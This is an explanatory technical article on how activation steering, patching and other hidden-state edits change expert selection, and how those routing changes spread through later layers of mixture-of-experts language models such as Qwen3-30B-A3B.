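# How a single hidden-state intervention changes expert choices in later layers of a mixture-of-experts transformer

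## Routers, expert paths and hidden-state interventions

A mixture-of-experts transformer is a language model with many sub-networks, called experts, in each layer, only a few of which run for each token (a word or piece of a word). In each layer, a small component called the router selects the experts based on the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that depth of the network. Researchers often change a hidden state partway through a run to learn what it encodes or to steer the model's behaviour. In a mixture-of-experts model, this can also change which experts run in the same layer or later ones. It is not obvious from the architecture whether these changes in routing spread, die out or persist.

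### One layer, step by step

A transformer gives every token a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned embedding of that token. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and as the channel through which layers communicate. They also note that a layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. An edit to the stream persists in the same way.

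Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes a convenient example, since much of the research on routing uses it. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 of the 128 run for each token. Of its 30.5 billion parameters, only about 3.3 billion are active for any one token, by the count in Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* The model normalises before each step: attention and the experts receive a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself carries on unscaled. For one token, with x as the stream at the start of the layer, the computation runs like this:

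```
u      = x + Attention(Norm(x), earlier tokens)
h      = Norm(u)
z      = W h                          (128 scores, one per expert)
S      = the 8 experts with the highest scores
g_i    = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j)        for each i in S
y      = Σ_{i in S} g_i f_i(h)
x_next = u + y
```

W is the router, a matrix with one row of 2,048 weights per expert, so each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and k is 8 in this model. A softmax over those experts turns their scores into gate weights, which are positive and add up to one. Each selected expert f_i, a small feed-forward network, processes the same input h, and the layer adds the sum of their outputs, weighted by the gate weights, to the stream. The other 120 experts do not run, and as Yoon and colleagues point out, their scores do not enter the result either.

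In a toy layer with four experts and k = 2, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 select experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an edit to the hidden state lowers the second score to 0.8 and raises the third to 0.9, expert 3 replaces expert 2, with a gate weight of 0.25. No score has moved by more than 0.4, but a quarter of the gate weight now goes to a different network. This happens more easily when the score margin is small. The margin is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one, which was 0.5 before the edit.

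Qwen3 rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one, but OLMoE does not, so its selected experts have a total weight of only about 0.4 (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, *What MoE Routing Controls*, 2026). Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores and add their output to that of the selected experts. An edit can change a shared expert's output by changing its input, but it cannot route a token away from that expert. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has one (*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2026), as does Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, 2026).

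| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (26 with routers) | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 |

### Expert sets and expert paths

A token's expert set S at a layer is the set of experts that the router selected there. Athmaram and colleagues define its expert path as the sequence of these sets across layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, record only the top-ranked expert at each layer in a band of adjacent layers, so a path through nine layers is a list of nine expert numbers. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts, each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets but only 128 possible top-ranked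 experts. An edit that replaces only the eighth-ranked expert changes the path under the first definition but not the second.

Expert numbers are local to a layer. Expert 5 in layer 10 and expert 5 in layer 11 are separate networks with separate weights, so a token that goes to expert 5 in both layers has not stayed with the same expert. Ye and colleagues call the raw numbers arbitrary. If the experts of a layer and the rows of W are shuffled in the same way, the model computes exactly what it did before.

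A meaningful comparison of expert choices looks at the same layer in two runs on the same input, the original run without the intervention and the edited run. Each expert, such as expert 5 in layer 11, is the same network in both runs. Rerouting means that the edited run selects a different set of experts from the original run at some layer. A routing cascade is rerouting in layers after the edit.

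### Editing the state, or forcing the route

A hidden-state intervention changes the stream during a run without changing the model's weights. The most familiar form, usually called activation steering, adds a vector. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the edited state is h + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α is a strength the experimenter chooses. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a common way to compute v, which is to average the difference in activations between opposing prompts over many examples.

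Another form of intervention, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one from a different run. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) recorded hidden states while a model worked through an arithmetic problem in writing. They then inserted one of those states, at the same layer, into a run whose prompt asked for only the answer. An experimenter can also remove a state's component along a chosen direction by subtracting the state's projection onto that direction.

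Steering, substitution and removal each amount to adding a vector δ to the residual stream. In steering, δ is αv, the same for every token. In substitution, δ is the donor run's state minus the receiving run's state. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) uses this form, with a strength setting that gives exact replacement at 1. In removal, δ is −(v·u)v for a unit vector v, so it is large for tokens with a large component along v and zero for tokens with none.

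In the strict sense, a single intervention changes the hidden state at one token and one layer, and the model then runs without further edits. Experimenters often edit repeatedly, for example by adding a steering vector at every generated token, or by restoring the donor's state after each remaining layer, as one control experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does. Repeated edits keep changing the later routers' inputs, so they reveal little about the effect of a single edit.

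Forcing the router's choice means changing its scores or its selection directly, without editing the hidden state. Athmaram and colleagues add a constant to one chosen expert's score in each of a band of layers, large enough to get that expert selected. Yoon and colleagues take one token at one layer, replace its selected experts with another set of the same size, recompute the gate weights and run the rest of the model normally. Du and colleagues copy in the router scores from another run.

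Athmaram and colleagues argue that forcing lets them attribute a change in the output to the choice of experts, because each expert still receives the same input as before. The input is exactly the same only at the first forced layer. Their main setting forces layers 16 to 31, so from layer 17 onwards the input also includes the effects of forcing layer 16. As they acknowledge, a strong bias also gives the favoured expert a larger gate weight than it would normally have.

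### Where in the layer the edit lands

The position of an edit determines the first router it can affect. If δ enters the stream before the router, at x or u in the equations above, it reaches h and the scores, and may change which experts that layer selects. If δ enters after the experts' output has joined the stream, that layer has already selected its experts, so only later selections can change. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 47, an edit in layer 20 can affect 28 routers if it comes before that layer's router and 27 if it comes after. An edit after layer 47 can't change any expert selections in that pass.

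Papers differ on which of these points they call the "hidden state". Mehrafarin and colleagues replace the output of a whole layer. Their two models have no experts, but in a mixture-of-experts model the same patch could affect only the routers in later layers. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, add their vectors at the router's input, before that layer selects its experts. Du and colleagues compare several points within the same layer: the router scores, the selected experts' combined output before it is added to the residual stream, and the stream just afterwards. When they replace the combined output in a model with a shared expert, they leave the shared expert's contribution unchanged.

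An edit made before the router does not always change which experts it selects. Zhang and colleagues remove the router-visible component of their vectors, the part that can affect the router's scores, so the edited layer selects the same experts as before. They point out that the selection in later layers may still change, because the rest of the vector passes through further nonlinear steps and can shift the scores there.

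### What can happen in the layers that follow

A layer-by-layer comparison of the two runs, starting at the edit, might show their expert sets diverging further with depth, with one mismatched expert at first, then three, then six. The edited run might instead return to the original choices and finish with the same experts as the original run. Or it might stay on a different path, with the number of mismatched experts roughly constant.

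The layer equations allow all of these. Expert paths can diverge because a different expert adds a different output to the residual stream, which changes the input to later routers. They can also return to the original path, because a change in router scores has no effect on top-k selection unless it alters which experts score highest, and because each further layer adds output to the stream that may have little to do with the edit.

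An edit can still affect the computation after both runs return to choosing the same experts. The hidden states can still differ, so the same experts may be processing different inputs with different gate weights, and the runs can choose different experts again at a later layer where the router scores are closer. If the number of mismatched experts stays steady across layers, the count alone cannot show whether the edited token is following a coherent route that another kind of token would normally take, or whether each layer has a new, unrelated swap.

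### Why expert replacement bears on the question, and where it falls short

Most direct measurements of later routing come from experiments that replace experts or bias routers, and few come from editing one hidden state. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose three layers and replace experts at the last token of a prompt. In one, two or all three of these layers, they swap one of the eight active experts (the strongest, fourth-strongest or weakest) for one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts. The model recomputes the gate weights for the new set. Any chosen layer without a swap keeps its original experts, and all other layers select freely. Xu and colleagues observe that replacing an expert changes the input to later layers, which may then select different experts.

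Like an expert swap, a hidden-state edit affects later layers through the residual stream. Those layers receive only the stream's current value, regardless of how it was produced. If a swap changes one layer's output from y to y′, then adding δ = y′ − y to the stream after that layer in an otherwise untouched run produces exactly the same computation in all later layers. Every single-layer expert replacement is therefore equivalent to some hidden-state edit. The converse does not hold, because a swap can change the stream only by limited amounts and in limited directions.

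Swapping experts changes only the expert layer's output, which limits how much it can alter the residual stream. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, report that this output is about 17% of the stream's magnitude in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and exchanging one expert in eight usually changes only a portion of it. Steering vectors don't have this limit, and the calibrated vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* are far larger than the activation changes that arise naturally in the models it studies. Each router reads a normalised copy of the stream, so an edit's effect depends on its size relative to the stream, which can differ greatly between expert swaps and steering vectors.

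They also tend to point in different directions. A swap moves the stream by the difference between two experts' outputs, plus a small correction for the new gate weights. A steering vector points wherever the contrast between two sets of prompts happens to point. Caruzzo and colleagues give an identity that makes a further difference visible. When the hidden state and the gate weights both change between two runs, the experts' combined output changes by

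```
y′ − y = Σ (g′_i − g_i) f_i(h)  +  Σ g′_i ( f_i(h′) − f_i(h) )
              routing term                content term
```

where the sums run over all experts and unselected ones have weight zero. A swap produces only the routing term at its own layer, because h has not changed. An edit before the router can produce both terms, and its own δ remains in the stream besides. An edit after the expert layer produces neither at that layer and contributes δ alone.

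Replacement experiments thus measure how later routers respond to a fairly small change in the hidden state, in a direction that the layer's own experts can write. A larger edit will probably change more expert choices in many cases, but direction also matters. A long vector in directions that barely affect later routers' scores could change fewer choices than a short one that switches the selection between two closely scored experts.

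## When an edit changes which experts are selected

Each router score is a weighted sum of the router's input, so an edit that changes the input from h to h + d changes the scores from Wh to Wh + Wd. The same d therefore adds the same Wd to every token's scores. Whether this changes which experts are selected for a token depends on how close together that token's scores already were.

### The router-visible part

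Expert i's score is w_i·h, where w_i is its row in the router matrix W. A vector at right angles to every row adds nothing to any score. Ye and colleagues use this fact to split a hidden state in two. They compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and keep the columns of V with non-zero singular values. These are perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space of W, meaning every direction that some combination of its rows can produce. Projecting h onto that space gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is router-blind:

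```
h_vis     = V Vᵀ h
h_blind   = h − V Vᵀ h
W h_blind = U Σ Vᵀ h − U Σ (Vᵀ V) Vᵀ h = 0
```

The last line is zero because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The split is exact and needs no training data. It also applies to an edit d, so only VVᵀd can change the scores. A blind edit leaves the selected experts and their gate weights unchanged, but it still affects the layer's output because those experts process all of h.

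The visible space has at most one dimension per expert, which is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B. A randomly oriented edit would have about a quarter of its length in the visible space in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about a tenth in GPT-OSS-20B.

Edits built from a model's own activations don't point in random directions, though. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where hidden states are largest, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A simple classifier given only the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top-ranked expert correctly about 30–80% of the time, compared with a few percent when given a random 2%. An edit concentrated on those largest coordinates will probably change the router's scores more than a random edit of the same length.

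An edit that raises all scores equally doesn't change which experts are selected, because it changes neither the ranking of the scores nor the softmax weights. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove this effect by subtracting the mean row of W from every row. With 128 experts, this leaves at most 127 dimensions along which an edit can change the selection. In the four models they tested, the reduced router selected exactly the same experts as the original.

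They also tried keeping the same number of directions but choosing those along which hidden states vary most. A trained linear decoder recovered only 41–80% of the selected experts from these, compared with about 99% or more from the router's own directions. A large change along the most variable directions is therefore a poor sign that the selected experts will change. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states have similar router scores, while pairs with dissimilar hidden states may have similar or different scores.

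### The swap condition

Take a selected expert j and an unselected expert i. Before the edit, j leads by z_j − z_i. The edit puts i ahead when

```
(w_i − w_j) · d  >  z_j − z_i
```

The left side is how much the edit raises i's score relative to j's. The expert set changes when at least one pair of an unselected and a selected expert meets this condition. With 8 of 128 experts selected, there are 960 such pairs. The score margin is the smallest lead of a selected expert over an unselected one. The pair with the smallest lead need not be the one that swaps, because the edit may raise another unselected expert's relative score by more.

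If every score moves by less than half the margin, the set of selected experts can't change. Even if the lowest selected score falls and the highest unselected score rises, together they close less than the full margin. Labzin and colleagues prove this, and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) derives it independently. Larger movements don't guarantee a swap, since the scores may all move together.

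For any one pair, the shortest edit that produces a tie points along w_i − w_j, the direction in which the edit gains most on the lead per unit of length. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest such length over all pairs:

```
distance = min over selected j, unselected i of  (z_j − z_i) / ||w_j − w_i||
```

A larger lead can take a shorter edit to overcome, because the required length is the lead divided by the distance between the two experts' rows. A lead of 0.1 between experts whose rows are 0.5 apart takes an edit of length 0.2, while a lead of 0.2 between experts whose rows are 2 apart takes only 0.1. Experts with nearly identical rows are hard to swap because almost any edit changes both scores by nearly the same amount.

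Few edits point straight at the nearest boundary, and in 2,048 dimensions a random edit typically moves the state towards any given boundary by only about a forty-fifth of the edit's length. If the edit adds a steering vector v at strength α directly to the router's input, the first swap occurs when α reaches the smallest value of (z_j − z_i) / ((w_i − w_j)·v), taken over pairs of a selected expert j and an unselected expert i for which v raises z_i relative to z_j. An experimenter can calculate this threshold from the original run alone.

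Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe these boundaries as flat surfaces that divide the space of router inputs into regions, each with a fixed expert set. On most of each surface, exactly two experts tie at the cut-off, and places where three or more tie take up a vanishing share of the nearby space. They prove that a state drifting at random will almost surely leave its region through a two-way tie, so the first change replaces a single expert. They warn that structured perturbations may behave differently. A steering vector is structured, and an experimenter usually adds it in one step, which can carry the state across many boundaries and replace several experts at once.

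### Normalisation before the router

Most edits enter the residual stream ahead of the normalisation step. In Qwen3, this step divides the stream u by its root-mean-square size r, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Write c for the vector of those weights, ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, δ for the edit to the stream and r′ for the size of the stream after the edit. Then

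```
z′ = (r / r′) z + W (c ⊙ δ) / r′

i overtakes j when   (w_i − w_j) · (c ⊙ δ)  >  r (z_j − z_i)
```

The new size r′ cancels out of the swap condition because it scales both experts' scores equally, but the old size r remains. If the stream is twice as large and the scores are the same, the edit has to be twice as long to cause the same swap. A steering strength that changes no experts in one layer may therefore change several in another just because the stream is smaller there.

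Normalisation also gives blind edits a small effect on the gate weights. If W(c ⊙ δ) is zero but the edit enlarges the stream, all the scores shrink by the same factor. Their ranking stays the single same, but the softmax becomes flatter. For example, shrinking scores of 2.0 and 1.5 by a fifth changes the gate weights from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.60 and 0.40. If a router also adds a fixed bias to each score, as in the general form that Tran Huu and colleagues analyse, the biases do not shrink, so a change in the stream's size alone can reorder the experts.

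When δ is very large, the term (r/r′)z almost disappears and the scores approach those that δ alone would receive. A strong enough steering vector added before the router would therefore send every token to the same experts in that layer.

### A worked swap

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, an edit might lower the second score by 0.08 and raise the third by 0.05.

| Expert | Score before | Change | Score after | Gate weight before | Gate weight after |
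|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.622 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.08 | 1.42 | 0.378 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.05 | 1.45 | 0 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Expert 2's score was 0.1 above expert 3's. The edit raises expert 3's score by 0.13 relative to expert 2's, so the router selects expert 3 instead. If the edit had raised both scores by 0.08, the selection would have stayed the same. Expert 1's score does not change, but its gate weight rises slightly because it now shares the total weight with expert 3, whose new score is lower than expert 2's was before the edit.

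If we apply the same edit gradually, experts 2 and 3 tie at a score of about 1.44 when about 77% of it has been applied. The output is 0.637 f_1 + 0.363 f_2 just before the tie and becomes 0.637 f_1 + 0.363 f_3 just after it. Expert 1's contribution is the same on both sides, so the output jumps by 0.363 (f_3 − f_2).

The general case works the same way. Two tied experts have equal scores and so equal gate weights, and replacing one with the other leaves the softmax total unchanged. If that common weight is g, the layer's output jumps by

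```
g (f_i − f_j)
```

The jump does not shrink with the edit, so even a tiny edit causes the full jump if it moves a token across a boundary. Tran Huu and colleagues show this in a four-layer image classifier with 32 experts per layer and four selected. They chose an input with a large jump nearby and made smaller and smaller changes across the boundary. The difference in output persisted as the changes approached zero. When they kept the same model weights but let experts just below the cut-off contribute gradually, the difference vanished. Their example proves that such jumps exist in a trained model, but it is little evidence of how large typical jumps are, because they chose it for its large jump.

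### How large the jump is

The expert that drops out at a boundary is always the lowest-ranked of the k selected experts, so its gate weight g cannot exceed 1/k. With eight selected experts whose weights add up to one, g is at most 0.125. In OLMoE, where the selected weights add up to only about 0.4, the limit is about 0.05. The jump is small if g is small or if the expert that drops out and its replacement produce similar outputs.

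*HDA-MoE* (2026) measured the combined effect by replacing experts rather than editing hidden states. For each token and layer, it replaced one selected expert with a candidate ranked just below the cut-off. When the replaced expert was not the top one, the layer's combined outputs before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 across four models. Replacing the top expert changed the output more.

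Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.949 differ by about 32% of their length. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where Caruzzo and colleagues put the experts' output at about 17% of the stream's magnitude, a 32% change in that output would shift the stream by about 5%. Swaps right at the boundary should usually have a smaller effect, since the average also covers the second-ranked and other high-ranked experts.

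Other evidence suggests that the lowest-ranked experts matter little for a model's best answer. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) halved the number of active experts in five models. Accuracy on science and competition mathematics questions barely changed when the model always chose its most probable next token. They then tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct by keeping each token's top five experts and drawing the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32, in every layer. The success rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on problems that the model already solved reliably. On the hardest problems, the written solutions differed more from one another than when the researchers only raised the randomness of word choice. Swapping low-ranked experts can therefore change how the model works through a problem, even when it rarely makes the solution wrong.

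A large edit can have a large effect even when the jump at each boundary is small. As an edit grows strong enough to remove the top-ranked expert, that expert first drops to the lowest selected rank and loses most of its gate weight. The output changes smoothly during this decline, so the final jump accounts for only part of the total change.

### How close tokens are to a swap

Many tokens in current models lie near a boundary. Chen and colleagues averaged the router's probabilities at each rank in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, after a softmax over all 128 experts. The first and fifth ranks differed by more than 3.9 percentage points, but the fifth and thirty-second differed by less than 1.5, an average of less than 0.06 points per rank. The cut-off between the eighth and ninth experts falls within this flatter range. The same pattern appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, Ling-lite-1.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct.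 Individual tokens can still have wide margins that are not visible in these averages.

*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) reports that, in small models trained from scratch, near-ties rose from 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts to 23% with 64. A decision counted as a near-tie if the margin was below 1% of the spread of that token's scores. The models all selected a quarter of their experts and had the same total and active size.

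Xin also compared training runs that differed only in the order in which numbers were added, which changes the rounding. After eight training steps, when a flipped decision was paired at random with an unflipped one, the flipped decision had the smaller margin 97–100% of the time. By step 128, the models' weights had drifted apart and the margin predicted flips much less well. These differences came from training rather than from edits to a hidden state, but the early flips match what the swap condition predicts for very small score changes.

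*L2R* (2026) tested something closer to an edit by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to router inputs. A standard linear router kept the same top expert 97.4% of the time. The overlap between its old and new top-eight sets, measured as shared experts divided by all experts in either set, averaged 0.968. A single swap gives an overlap of 7/9, so if every changed set had exactly one swap, about one set in seven would have changed. Another router in the test, which scored experts in a low-dimensional space, kept the same top expert only 67% of the time. The test does not show how routers respond to steering vectors, which are not random and may be larger.

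An experimenter can't tell from a token's distance to a boundary which concepts would push it across. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) decomposed hidden states into many simpler features and estimated how removing each one would affect each expert's selection. The 20 features that best predicted an expert's selection typically fell into about 11 groups with distinct meanings. One expert was active on C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as on herbs and spices. An edit meant to add one concept could therefore raise the score of an expert whose other uses seem unrelated to that concept.

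### Blind to one router, visible to the next

Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on about two million tokens in six models. Each probe used one of the two parts of a hidden state to predict the top-ranked expert in the same layer or the next.

| Part of the state | Top expert, same layer | Top expert, next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
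| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The visible part contains everything the router uses, so its 99% accuracy in predicting the current layer's expert choice mostly confirms that the split works. Its accuracy falls to 35% for the next layer's choice. Guessing evenly among the 32 to 128 experts in these models would be right only 1–3% of the time, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they say the visible part has almost no information about the next choice. The blind part is about twice as accurate for that choice. It also changes less between layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75–0.90. Ye and colleagues infer that the experts turn material from the blind part into the signal that drives the next router.

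The probes show that this information is available in the blind part, but not that the next router uses it. The blind part cannot affect the selection in its own layer, yet a probe can often predict that selection from it, as the 67% figure shows, because the two parts vary together across tokens. Ye and colleagues call this relationship correlative. Correlation could also explain some of the blind part's success at predicting the next layer's selection. To test the causal claim, an experimenter would have to change the blind part alone and record which experts the next layer selects. Ye and colleagues suggest such interventions but do not run them.

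The layer equations alone show that an edit in the blind part can have a causal effect. The edit stays in the residual stream, and the next router's matrix has different rows. A vector at right angles to one router's rows will generally not be at right angles to the next router's rows, so part of the edit becomes visible to the next router. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who remove the visible part of their steering vectors, apply further corrections in later layers.

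Some models may have no hidden-state direction that every router misses. Each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 routers is sensitive to up to 128 independent directions, so about 16 routers are enough to cover all 2,048 dimensions unless their row spaces overlap heavily. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 routers with 32 experts each, which together cover at most 768 of its 2,880 dimensions. This leaves at least 2,112 independent directions that no router matrix picks up directly. An edit along one of these can still change later selections indirectly, because the experts and attention layers process it and add their altered outputs to the residual stream.

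## How a changed selection reaches later routers

At the edited token, an edit can reach later routers only through the residual stream. Because layers only add to this stream, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures a layer's contribution by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it. For the same reason, subtracting the original run's stream from the edited run's stream measures how the edit changed the stream.

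For one token, let x_t be the stream entering layer t, a_t the attention output and y_t the output of the expert layer, including any shared experts. Primes mark the edited run. If an edit δ enters the stream just before layer m, then

```
x_{t+1}  = x_t  + a_t  + y_t
x'_{t+1} = x'_t + a'_t + y'_t

x'_t − x_t = δ + Σ (a'_s − a_s) + Σ (y'_s − y_s)      s = m, …, t−1
```

The difference at layer t is the initial edit plus every later difference in attention and expert outputs. This total can shrink only if the later differences partly cancel it. The scores at router t change by W_t(Norm(u'_t) − Norm(u_t)), where u_t = x_t + a_t.

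### Smooth responses and jumps

If layer s selects the same experts in both runs, a small enough change in its input causes only a small change in its output. If it selects a different expert, the output also jumps.

The two can be separated by applying the edit gradually. Let p be the portion applied, from 0 to 1, and let f(p) be any quantity that depends on it, such as one expert's score at a later router. Xu and colleagues give the identity

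```
f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ (df/dp) dp + Σ_j [ f(p_j⁺) − f(p_j⁻) ]
```

where the p_j are the points at which some router changes its selection, and the signs mean just after and just before. The total effect is an integral of derivatives plus the jumps at selection boundaries. The proof takes one step. Between boundaries f is smooth, so its change there is the integral of its derivative, and the jumps fill the gaps between the pieces. Xu and colleagues state the identity for the difference between two answers' scores as they blend one expert's output into another's. The proof needs only finitely many boundaries and bounded derivatives between them, so it also covers a hidden-state edit.

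In the earlier four-expert swap, the jump moved a gate weight of 0.363 from expert 2 to expert 3. If we ignore the change in the experts' input, the smooth pieces before and after the jump changed no gate weight by more than 0.015. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies the permanent removal of experts and likewise separates substituting one expert for another from reweighting those that remain. It reports that the reweighting error is typically small.

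A jump in f includes all the effects of an expert swap on later layers in the same pass. If a swap in layer 21 pushes layer 25 across a boundary, both swaps happen at the same p_j and appear as one jump in the identity. A single term of the sum can therefore include a whole cascade of routing changes, and that term can be close to zero if the later effects cancel.

Methods that estimate an effect by adding up derivatives miss the jumps caused by expert swaps, however many points they sample. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on OLMoE by scaling the input embeddings from zero to their real values and summing the gradients along the way. When the routers selected freely, the median error was 56% of the true change in the output with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts selected for the real input, the error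 fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Swaps thus explain much of the error but not all. The test also changed every token's embedding, and by much more than a typical edit changes one hidden state.

Caruzzo and colleagues divide a layer's output change differently. Their routing term covers smooth changes in gate weights as well as expert swaps, and their content term covers the change that comes from experts responding to a changed input. They compared runs with and without a worked example in the prompt. The routing term ranged from about 2% of the residual stream's magnitude in Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 6% in OLMoE, and the content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing term across the seven models they tested. At least in this comparison, most of the difference that expert layers passed on came from the content term, even though many tokens also changed experts.

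### A recurrence for later router scores

Xu and colleagues estimate how a swap spreads without running the edited model. At the layer with the swap, they calculate how far its gate weights have moved beyond what a linear estimate predicts. They multiply this excess by the experts' outputs to get the extra vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They then use derivatives recorded in the original run to convert this vector into score changes at every later router. At the next router, they apply the actual top-k rule to the changed scores. If its gate weights also move by more than the linear estimate, that layer adds an extra vector too, and they add its effect to the score changes at the routers after it. The calculation takes one pass through the layers in order.

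In symbols, with d_t now standing for the change in the scores at router t:

```
r_s = g_s(z_s + d_s) − g_s(z_s) − L_s d_s
d_t = Σ_{s<t} H_ts r_s
```

The function g_s turns scores into gate weights, with zeros for unselected experts, and L_s is its derivative at the original scores. The term r_s is the change in gate weights at layer s minus its linear part, which L_s gives. Each entry of H_ts is the amount by which one unit of gate weight on an expert in layer s changes an expert's score at router t. Xu and colleagues compute H_ts as T_ts E_s, where the columns of E_s are the candidate experts' outputs and T_ts is the derivative of router t's scores with respect to what layer s writes. When they force a swap, g_s uses the forced set of experts, so r_s is not zero even though the incoming scores have not changed.

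The recurrence subtracts L_s d_s because T_ts already includes the linear response of the gate weights in the layers between s and t. Without the subtraction, the recurrence would count that response twice.

The four-expert example shows how r_s behaves.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gate weight | +0.012 | −0.378 | +0.366 | 0 |
| Linear estimate | +0.019 | −0.019 | 0 | 0 |
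| Remainder r_s | −0.007 | −0.359 | +0.366 | 0 |

The linear estimate leaves out expert 3 because a small enough change in its score would not get it selected. If the edit had lowered expert 2's score by 0.08 without raising expert 3's, expert 2 would have stayed ahead at 1.42 against 1.40, and no entry of r_s would have exceeded 0.0002. For small edits, r_s is therefore close to zero unless one expert replaces another, in which case it is roughly as large as the gate weight that moves between them.

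The published recurrence starts from a forced swap. For a hidden-state edit, the same derivation gives one extra term:

```
d_t = J_t δ + Σ_{s<t} H_ts r_s
```

Here J_t is the derivative of router t's scores with respect to the stream at the point of the edit. The first term is the linear response to the edit, which exists even if no router changes its selection. The second term comes mostly from swaps. Xu and colleagues run their version twice, first with later selections free and then with them fixed. Adding the difference between the two runs to a derivative-based prediction makes the prediction more accurate in both models they test.

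The recurrence is an approximation because it keeps nearly everything except the gates at its original values. E_s holds what each expert would output for the original input, but an edit changes that input. The derivatives treat attention, normalisation and the experts' own responses as linear, and they assume the original experts throughout. If layer 30 swaps an expert, the estimate of layer 25's effect on router 35 still includes the expert that layer 30 no longer uses. Xu and colleagues warn that strong changes in the experts' input can remain hard to predict even when the routing is modelled. These assumptions would be less accurate for a strong steering vector than for a swap of one expert in eight.

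### What strengthens or weakens the difference

Moving gate weight g from expert j to expert i at layer s changes the score of expert m at router t by about g times the difference between the H_ts entries for i and j. The swap has little effect on that score if both experts affect it equally, however large their outputs are. Part of each entry is a direct effect, which depends on how well the expert's output aligns with row m of the later router. The rest is the indirect effect through the attention and expert layers in between.

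Evidence that alignment predicts influence comes from dense models, which have no experts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed one or two neurons that carry a model's true-or-false judgement by graded amounts, and measured how later units' contributions to that judgement responded. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably and nearly in proportion to the change. The response was stronger where the later unit's input weights aligned with what the edited neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across four models. Routers also read the stream through fixed weights, so a similar pattern is likely, but they did not test routers.

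Of those 68 units, 52 worked against the edited neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold elsewhere. However, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

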